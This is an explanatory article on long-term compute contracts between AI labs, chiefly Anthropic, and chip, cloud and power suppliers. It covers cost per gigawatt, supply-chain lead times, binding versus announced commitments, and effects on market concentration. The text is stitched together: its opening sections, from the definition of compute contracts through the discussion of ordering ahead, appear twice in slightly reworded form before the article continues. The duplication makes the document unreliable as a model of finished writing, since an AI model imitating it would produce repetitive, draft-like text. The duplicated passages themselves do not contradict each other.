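# Long-term compute contracts between AI labs and their suppliers, and their effect on market concentration in chips and power

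## What AI labs buy when they sign for gigawatts

Under a long-term compute contract, an AI developer pays a supplier over several years for the processing capacity to train and run its models. This capacity, called compute, includes the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them. The most important buyers are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta can pay for chips and buildings out of their older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't. Since 2025, those two have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with several chip makers and cloud companies at once. Anthropic's commitments alone came to $895.4 billion through 2045, according to a November 2026 report in The Indian Express, and it cannot back out of most of them.

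A lab uses this capacity for research, which includes training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. At Anthropic, research takes the larger part. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which cites the company's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public).

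### From chip design to power plant

The core of the purchase is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, called GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original purpose, and AMD sells a competing line. Google designs its tensor processing units, or TPUs, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon has a chip called Trainium. A new design takes roughly two to three years to get from plan to volume production, but new generations appear more often because design teams work on overlapping schedules.

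None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators. They send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms and takes roughly three months to process a silicon wafer. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in one unit. To work at full speed, the accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity, and a finished stack takes them around half a year. Foxconn and a few other manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the accelerators into servers and racks, which takes weeks once the parts arrive. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs that work as one machine.

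A data centre also needs a building with cooling and electrical equipment, which takes between one and three years to put up. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had a target of 12 months, the shortest among the gigawatt-scale sites that Quartz (2026) described in May. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, expects the first phase to start up in January 2028. Labour can be as hard to find as equipment. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, and eventually asked the union for travelling workers at extra cost.

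To connect the building to the grid, its developer joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. In crowded regions the wait can last several years. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The last step is generating the power. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and a buyer who hasn't already reserved one waits years. A new nuclear plant can easily take a decade.

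These times can overlap, since a developer can order chips while the building goes up. But the slowest steps are electrical, which is why former cryptocurrency miners, who already had land with power lines, now supply AI labs. Anthropic first sought very large sites, then ones of 200 megawatts, and then ones as small as 50, which it would supplement with batteries and natural gas.

### How much a gigawatt is

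A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz counted five data centres of that size due to come online in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months.

Buyers and sellers quote capacity in gigawatts partly because the power supply limits what a site can hold, and partly because the contracts extend further into the future than anyone's chip plans. Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and nobody can yet say how many chips that will be. Watts are also a common unit for different chips. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt of capacity, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal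 With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). That is more than a kilowatt per chip, while an Nvidia GPU of the same period needs nearly three.

That last number comes from three factors that Epoch AI worked out, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For each watt that the GPUs draw, the servers draw 1.53 watts in total, because they also contain ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management machines multiply this by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak, for a total of 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts. Nvidia rates a GPU in this system at about 1,200 watts, so each one uses 2.44 × 1,200 ≈ 2,930 watts of the site's supply, and a gigawatt can supply 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,930 ≈ 341,000 GPUs.

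For Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after that, Foxconn estimates about 3,557 racks per gigawatt at about $9.1 million each, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 3,557 × 72 ≈ 256,000 GPUs, and the racks cost 3,557 × $9.1 million ≈ $32.4 billion. Foxconn estimates a total of up to $47 billion, which leaves up to about $15 billion for everything else.

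Other estimates differ, partly because people mean different things by a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is hardware. Its figure per gigawatt of total facility power is closer to $30 billion, because a gigawatt of servers needs about 1.6 gigawatts at the site boundary (1.14 × 1.4). The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per GB200 rack, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein's explanation was that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips, and Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin is consistent with that.

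| Estimate | What the gigawatt covers | GPUs (calculated) | Capital cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, typical site | whole facility | 341,000 | about $30bn |
| Epoch AI, typical site | servers only | 545,000 | $44bn |
| Bernstein, GB200 | unspecified | 427,000 | $35bn |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | stated as total capacity | 256,000 | up to $47bn |

(The GPU counts for Epoch AI's rows assume GB200 systems; the count for Bernstein is $35 billion ÷ $5.9 million × 72.) If the chip and the point where power is measured are unknown, about the most precise estimate for an announced gigawatt is 250,000 to 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and $30–50 billion.

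Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI modelled a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a US hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), and estimated that it would cost $8.5 billion a year. The model's inputs include an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and an average overhead factor of 1.14, which work out to about $590 million a year for electricity, or some 7% of the total. The contracts are measured in power because power is hard to get. Far more of the money goes to chips. The blog Techflie (2025) relays a Bernstein calculation that Nvidia keeps nearly 30% of all spending on an AI data centre as profit, or around $10 billion of the $35 billion total in Bernstein's calculation. In the same post, the investment bank TD Cowen puts TSMC's earnings from a gigawatt at $1.3 billion, though no other company could easily take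 over its work.

### Who signs with whom

The oldest arrangement is between a lab and a cloud company, which owns the data centres and rents out computing capacity. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of the money on their clouds. Anthropic has since added Microsoft as a cloud supplier. All three also resell Claude to their own customers and develop or sell models that compete with it. The Hindustan Times reported that their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

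Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Anthropic has contracts with two of them, Fluidstack and Lambda, and works with the former crypto miners TeraWulf and Hut 8 on construction. These smaller firms already have land and power, so they can deliver sooner than Amazon and Microsoft, which have a backlog of demand. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a twenty-year lease in TeraWulf's filings for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery across 2027 and 2028.

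A lab can also deal directly with chip makers, as OpenAI did with Nvidia and AMD in 2025. The AMD deal included warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. Anthropic now buys from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. Under this arrangement, the lab does much of what a cloud company used to do for it.

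Labs also buy compute from the owners of rival labs. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains the Grok models. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II sites, while xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

### Why they order so far ahead

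Anthropic's prospectus, according to Downing, describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months before the company needs it. This is nearly unavoidable because a lab that orders a building and its chips today is unlikely to have either running within the year. The difficulty is that the lab has to guess its own growth over the same period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned to grow about tenfold in the year but was growing at an 80-fold pace, as reported in Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Before that, a shortage of compute had led Anthropic to limit free use and raise some prices.

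A lab short of compute can rent it quickly, but at a higher price. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives the example of the SpaceX capacity, whose cost had reached about $3.1 billion a month by October, and Anthropic tells investors that short-term compute could weigh on its margins. Ordering too much is worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) reports a podcast from early that year in which Amodei imagined buying a trillion dollars' worth of compute to start at the end of 2027. He said the company would then go bankrupt if its revenue were only $800 billion. By November, he was calling compute "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*).

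Labs sign early because of the lead time, but I think the supplier's risk better explains why they sign for ten or twenty years.

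## What AI labs buy when they sign for gigawatts

In a long-term compute contract, an AI developer agrees to pay a supplier over several years for the processing capacity it uses to train and run its models. Compute here includes the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them. The most important buyers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, the "frontier labs" that train the most capable models. Google and Meta can pay for chips and buildings out of their older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't, and since 2025 they have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with several chip makers and cloud companies at once. Anthropic's commitments alone came to $895.4 billion through 2045, according to a November 2026 report in The Indian Express, and it cannot back out of most of them.

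Labs use this capacity for research, which includes training new models, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Research takes the larger share at Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the company's IPO prospectus that an estimated third or less of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

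### From chip design to power plant

The core of the purchase is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, which it sells as GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original purpose), and AMD sells a competing line. Google designs its tensor processing units, or TPUs, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon has a chip called Trainium. A new design takes roughly two to three years to go from plan to volume production, but new generations appear more often because design teams' work overlaps.

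None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators. They send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms and takes roughly three months to process a silicon wafer. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in one unit. To work at full speed, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips and sits beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity, and a finished stack takes them around half a year. Foxconn and a few other manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the accelerators into servers and racks, which takes weeks once the parts arrive. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs that work as one machine.

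The site also needs a building with cooling and electrical equipment, which takes between one and three years to put up. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had a target of 12 months, the shortest of the gigawatt-scale sites that Quartz (2026) described in May. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, expects the first phase to start up in January 2028. Labour can be as hard to find as equipment. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, The Indian Express reported, and the two companies eventually asked the union for travelling workers at extra cost.

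To connect the building to the grid, its developer joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. In crowded regions the wait can last several years. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The last step is generation. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and a new buyer waits years for one. A new nuclear plant can easily take a decade.

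These times partly overlap, since a developer can order chips while the building goes up. But the slowest steps are electrical, which is why former cryptocurrency miners, who already had land with power lines, now supply AI labs. Anthropic first wanted very large sites, but has come down to ones of 200 megawatts, and then to ones as small as 50, which it would supplement with batteries and natural gas.

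### How much a gigawatt is

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz, citing Epoch AI, reported that five data centres of that size were due to come online in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months.

Buyers and sellers quote capacity in gigawatts partly because power supply limits how many chips a site can run, and partly because the contracts extend further into the future than anyone's chip plans. Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and nobody can yet say how many chips that will be. Measuring in watts also makes it possible to compare different kinds of chips. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million TPUs and well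 over a gigawatt, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). That works out to something over a kilowatt per chip, compared with nearly three for an Nvidia GPU of the same period.

That last number comes from three factors that Epoch AI worked out, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For each watt the GPUs draw, the full servers draw 1.53, because they also contain ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management machines multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak, giving 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44. Nvidia rates each GPU at about 1,200 watts, so each one uses 2.44 × 1,200 ≈ 2,930 watts of the site's supply, and a gigawatt can power 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,930 ≈ 341,000 of them.

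Foxconn estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after that, would cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimate includes around 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32.4 billion in total, leaving about $15 billion of the $47 billion for everything else. At 72 GPUs per rack, a gigawatt would hold about 256,000 GPUs.

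Other estimates differ, partly because people mean different things by a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the capital cost is closer to $30 billion, because a gigawatt of servers needs about 1.6 gigawatts at the site boundary (1.14 × 1.4). Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per GB200 rack. Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein attributed the higher figure to Nvidia looking ahead to later, more expensive chips, and Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin appears to support this explanation.

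| Estimate | What the gigawatt covers | GPUs (calculated) | Capital cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, typical site | whole facility | 341,000 | about $30bn |
| Epoch AI, typical site | servers only | 545,000 | $44bn |
| Bernstein, GB200 | unspecified | 427,000 | $35bn |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | total capacity | 256,000 | up to $47bn |

(The GPU counts in Epoch AI's rows assume GB200 systems; the count for Bernstein is $35 billion ÷ $5.9 million × 72.) An announced gigawatt therefore corresponds to roughly a quarter to half a million Nvidia GPUs and $30–50 billion. It is hard to be much more precise without knowing which chip is used and where the power is measured.

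Electricity is a small part of the bill. Epoch AI modelled a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a US hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), and estimated that it would cost $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and an average power overhead factor of 1.14, which together imply about $590 million a year for electricity, some 7% of the total. The contracts are measured in power because power is hard to get. Chips account for much more of the spending. According to a Bernstein calculation reported by the blog Techflie (2025), Nvidia keeps nearly 30% of all spending on an AI data centre as profit, or around $10 billion of the estimated $35 billion per gigawatt. The same post cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC earns $1.3 billion from a gigawatt, though no other company could easily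 take over its work.

### Who signs with whom

The oldest arrangement is between a lab and a cloud company, which owns the data centres and rents them out. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spent much of the money on their clouds. It has since added Microsoft as a cloud supplier. All three also resell Claude to their own customers and build or sell models that compete with it. The Hindustan Times reported that their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic depends on them for sales as well as computing capacity.

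Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Anthropic has contracts with two of them, Fluidstack and Lambda, and works with the former crypto miners TeraWulf and Hut 8 on construction. These smaller firms already have land and power and can deliver sooner than Amazon and Microsoft, which have a backlog of demand. The leases can be very long. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease in a TeraWulf filing, for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery across 2027 and 2028.

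A lab can also buy directly from the chip maker. OpenAI did so with Nvidia and AMD in 2025, and AMD's deal gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. Anthropic now buys from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. The lab takes on much of what a cloud company used to do for it.

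Labs also buy capacity from companies that own rival labs. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the parent of xAI, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus site and at Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

### Why they order so far ahead

Anthropic's prospectus, according to Downing, describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months before the company needs it. This is close to unavoidable, because a lab that orders a building and its chips today is unlikely to have either running within the year. It is also painful, because the lab has to guess its own growth over the same period. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company had planned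 to grow about tenfold in the year but was growing at an 80-fold pace. A shortage of compute had already led it to limit free use and raise some prices.

A lab with too little compute can rent more on short notice, but at a higher price. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) gives the example of SpaceX capacity, for which Anthropic had by then agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month. Ordering too much is worse. In an early 2026 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Amodei imagined buying a trillion dollars' worth of compute to start at the end of 2027, and said the company would go bankrupt if its revenue were only $800 billion. By November he was calling compute "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces", according to Ghaffary and Forgash's *Anthropic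 CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (2026).

The lead time explains why labs sign early, but the owner's risk is the likelier reason they sign for ten or twenty years. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody knows how long it will last. A long contract with minimum payments moves that uncertainty from the equipment's owner to the lab.

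### From one cloud to several

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it any new order for capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in a wider agreement in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. By then OpenAI had a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, a 10-gigawatt deal with Nvidia and a 6-gigawatt deal with AMD. With Broadcom added, the year's announcements came to more than 30 gigawatts, though The Decoder cautions that much about the deals remains unclear. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion a gigawatt, that capacity would cost over $1 trillion to build. Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, estimates from Anthropic's deals that its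 capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade.

One reason to have several suppliers is that no single one could easily deliver that much. Another is that the suppliers also compete with the lab. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete with it. To keep its options open, Anthropic has written software that moves work between Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The software took years to build, so a smaller lab can't quickly copy the approach.

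Spreading orders this way protects a lab from depending on any one cloud or chip designer. It gives much less protection further up the supply chain, because all four kinds of chip rely on TSMC and on memory from the same three companies.

### Whether the contracts lock up supply or create it

Some argue that these contracts reduce competition by locking up scarce supply and entrenching a few firms. Others argue that large advance orders increase it by funding new chip makers and capacity that would not otherwise exist.

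The argument that these contracts lock up supply starts from the shortage of compute. Anthropic expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, and if supply is fixed for the next few years, whatever one buyer reserves is unavailable to the others. Erik Bernhardsson, who runs Modal, a New York seller of computing power, told reporters that "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity", though he has an interest because he needs capacity to sell. The suppliers also gain. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes Broadcom, Google and Amazon each holding more than $100 billion of Anthropic's commitments, mostly payable whether or not Anthropic uses what it bought. A lab with minimum payments to Amazon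 until 2036 has less to spend with chip makers that enter the market later. Observer adds that the suppliers also carry risks, since they have to build the capacity first and their returns depend on what it costs them.

Long-term contracts can help finance new capacity. Investors won't lend billions to a young data-centre company on its own credit, but they will lend against a lab's promise to pay. Epoch AI traces how this worked for Anthropic. Five companies issued about $15.2 billion of loans to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for the neocloud Fluidstack, and a separate structure raised roughly $35 billion of debt to buy TPUs. Fluidstack gets buildings and Google gains a large outside customer for its chips, which at least gives Nvidia more competition. But this new capacity partly depends on the credit of companies that were already large. Google gives conditional support in case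 Fluidstack stops paying rent, and Broadcom supports much of the TPU financing in case Anthropic stops paying.

Lawyers make a similar distinction about related deals, mainly those in which a big company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff. The National Law Review says such arrangements can help competition when they give start-ups capital and compute and leave them independent rivals, but can harm it when market power builds up through contracts. In both areas, judging the effect on competition means asking what would have happened without the deal.

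An order for chips that arrive within a year can only change who gets them, because a chip factory takes longer than that to build, but an order for 2030 can pay for a new factory. According to Forlini, Anthropic's public prospectus lists $417 billion of commitments starting in 2026 and 2027, and another $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. About three quarters of the money therefore begins too soon to have led to new chip factories, which favours the claim that these contracts lock up existing chip supply. The timing is weaker evidence about buildings, which go up faster. Some of the early contracts also run for twenty years, long enough to pay for several generations of hardware that no one has designed yet.

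## Telling binding commitments from announced ones

Anthropic's early orders can keep chips from other buyers only if Anthropic goes through with them, and the published totals combine required payments with spending that may never happen. In September 2026 CNA reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. That sum was not a true minimum, because it included up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX capacity that Anthropic could largely cancel on 90 days' notice. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) wrongly gave the same $518 billion as spending for the coming year. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) puts the bill for the twelve months from 30 September at $69.8 billion.

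Five questions would catch most of these mistakes:

- Is it a contract or a letter of intent? A letter of intent is a signed statement of plans that generally doesn't bind the parties to complete the deal. Even a contract can depend on conditions, such as a loan or a permit.
- Is the figure a minimum or a ceiling? "Up to" marks a ceiling. The dollars in an announcement can be a minimum while the gigawatts beside them are a ceiling.
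- Who pays if the capacity stands idle? Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.
- Who can leave, and on what notice? If either side can leave, the firm part of the deal is the initial period plus the notice.
- Does another deal count the same gigawatts? A chip maker, a cloud company and a landlord can each announce the same site.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon has a typical take-or-pay term. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that it has to pay the difference if it spends less. If it used $80 billion of services, it would still owe the other $30 billion. Anthropic can leave only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, moving work to another cloud saves it no money, so a competing cloud would have to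 offer much more than a lower price.

The gigawatts in the same deal are a much weaker commitment. The Decoder's *anthropic commits 200 billion to google cloud over five years* describes the Amazon deal as worth $100 billion for up to five gigawatts over ten years. At the $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year in Epoch AI's model, even $110 billion pays for only about 13 gigawatt-years, an average of 1.3 gigawatts over the decade. A steady climb from zero to five gigawatts would average 2.5. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than the mostly Nvidia hardware in the model, but the minimum spend probably doesn't pay for close to five gigawatts. Either Anthropic will spend far more than it has to, or the full capacity will arrive late, if it arrives at all.

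### What Anthropic owes each supplier

Anthropic had to describe its contracts to prospective shareholders, so outsiders know more about them than about any other lab's. The table compares the amounts in the confidential draft that CNA reported in September with the latest amounts in the public versions. The latest amounts come from Infobae and from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, which compares the filings of 26 October and 10 November.

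| Supplier | September draft | Latest, Oct–Nov | Runs to | What the figure is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111.1bn | $121.3bn | July 2033 | minimum, take-or-pay |
| Amazon | $110bn | $110bn | April 2036 | minimum, take-or-pay |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $47.2–49.2bn | 2033 | minimum, take-or-pay |
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | about $161bn | – | equipment leases; neither side can leave except on default |
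| Nscale | – | $44.6bn | 2033 | rental of Nvidia chips |
| Lambda | – | $41.3bn | 2034 | rental of Nvidia chips; either side can end a $34.9bn contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $84.5bn | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | ceiling; 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over $20bn | – | – | expected purchases |

Announced figures can be lower or higher than the binding minimum. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, with up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. A year later the minimum was over $47 billion. For Google, the $200 billion reported by The Decoder is well above the $121.3 billion minimum, and the difference is hard to trace. The Information, which broke the story, described the $200 billion as covering chips as well as cloud services, so it may include some of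 the $125–150 billion of Google chips reserved for 2028 to 2031, which the minimum leaves out.

The Broadcom line is an equipment lease. It is the largest commitment and among the firmest, although Anthropic can pay part of the rent in convertible notes. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* mentions a five-year lease with payments of $125.2 billion before interest. This may well cover the same equipment as the $161.2 billion, with interest explaining the difference. If so, adding the two would count most of the chips twice.

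A signed contract can become cancellable before it begins. Lambda's $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic, 85% of the Lambda total, depended on a lease for a building being secured by a set date. Nobody secured the lease in time, so either side can now cancel. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. Even so, a total of the money Anthropic can't avoid paying has to exclude the $34.9 billion.

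### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX's deal has the widest gap between the headline figure and the firm obligation. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* multiplied the original $1.25 billion a month by about three years. According to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, Elon Musk then explained on X that the agreement was a 180-day lease and that the 90 days' notice applied only after that. This detail was missing from the prospectus wording that Willison quoted. Barchart calls the deal a six-month rental, but if notice could only begin after the 180 days, the firm period was closer to nine months, or about $11 billion of the $45 billion.

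Anthropic and SpaceX have since amended their agreements several times. The maximum total is now $120.5 billion, and the full price of $3.1 billion a month applies once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The periods in which neither company can cancel end in January and March 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that, with 90 days' notice, the agreements could end in late April and late June. Seven months from December at $3.1 billion is $21.7 billion, so less than a fifth of the maximum is committed from December onwards. The true figure is below $21.7 billion because one agreement could end two months before the other.

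SpaceX can afford to let a customer leave early. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new compute pays for itself in less than a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. An owner that recovers its costs that fast doesn't need a ten-year contract. Buyers pay a higher price for the flexibility of short-term compute. Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter because demand had outgrown its contracts.

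Either side can exit the deal, and SpaceX owns a rival lab. It could take back the Colossus 1 site, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, for its own models or another customer. On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the deal wouldn't last beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. There are no reports of either side giving notice. The deal keeps these GPUs from other buyers of compute for months, and perhaps years.

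### Why Anthropic's total keeps changing

The published total of Anthropic's commitments rose from about $518 billion ($517 billion in some reports) to $895.4 billion in five weeks, but most of the increase probably didn't come from new orders. IBTimes UK noted that the first public prospectus, released on 26 October, left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and counted different items.

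| Date | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September | $518bn | six suppliers, including SpaceX's ceiling and AMD |
| 26 October | $542–567bn | $417bn starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150bn reserved for 2028–31 |
| 26 October | about $637bn | seven suppliers, with Nscale and Lambda but without AMD |
| 26 October | up to $750bn | cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| 26 October | $807bn | commitments and potential spending together |
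| 2 November | $895.4bn | all contracts and leases to 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | the same, after another amendment |

The $637 billion comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). It is exactly the sum of the October amounts, which are $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and the figures in the previous table for SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda. This is $119 billion more than CNA's total. SpaceX's higher ceiling adds $36 billion, Microsoft $13.5 billion, Google $3.4 billion, and Nscale and Lambda together $85.9 billion, while leaving out AMD subtracts $20 billion.

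The Nscale and Lambda contracts may not have been new. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a draft that still had the September amounts for Google and Microsoft but already listed up to $86 billion for the two neoclouds.

Adding $20 billion for AMD and $150 billion for the future Google chips to the $637 billion gives MarketWatch's $807 billion, though this is a guess at its method. Both thezvi and Downing round to about $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud contracts and up to $750 billion with chip leases. His "at least" has the same flaw as CNA's, because the $475 billion includes the whole SpaceX ceiling.

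Anthropic gave the $895.4 billion figure in the amendment of 2 November. The seven named suppliers account for about $644 billion of it, if Anthropic counted their deals at the headline amounts. The remaining $250 billion or so is probably mostly leases for buildings and equipment, some running until 2045. It may also include the $50 billion Fluidstack deal that The Indian Express reported. About half of the total falls due after 2030.

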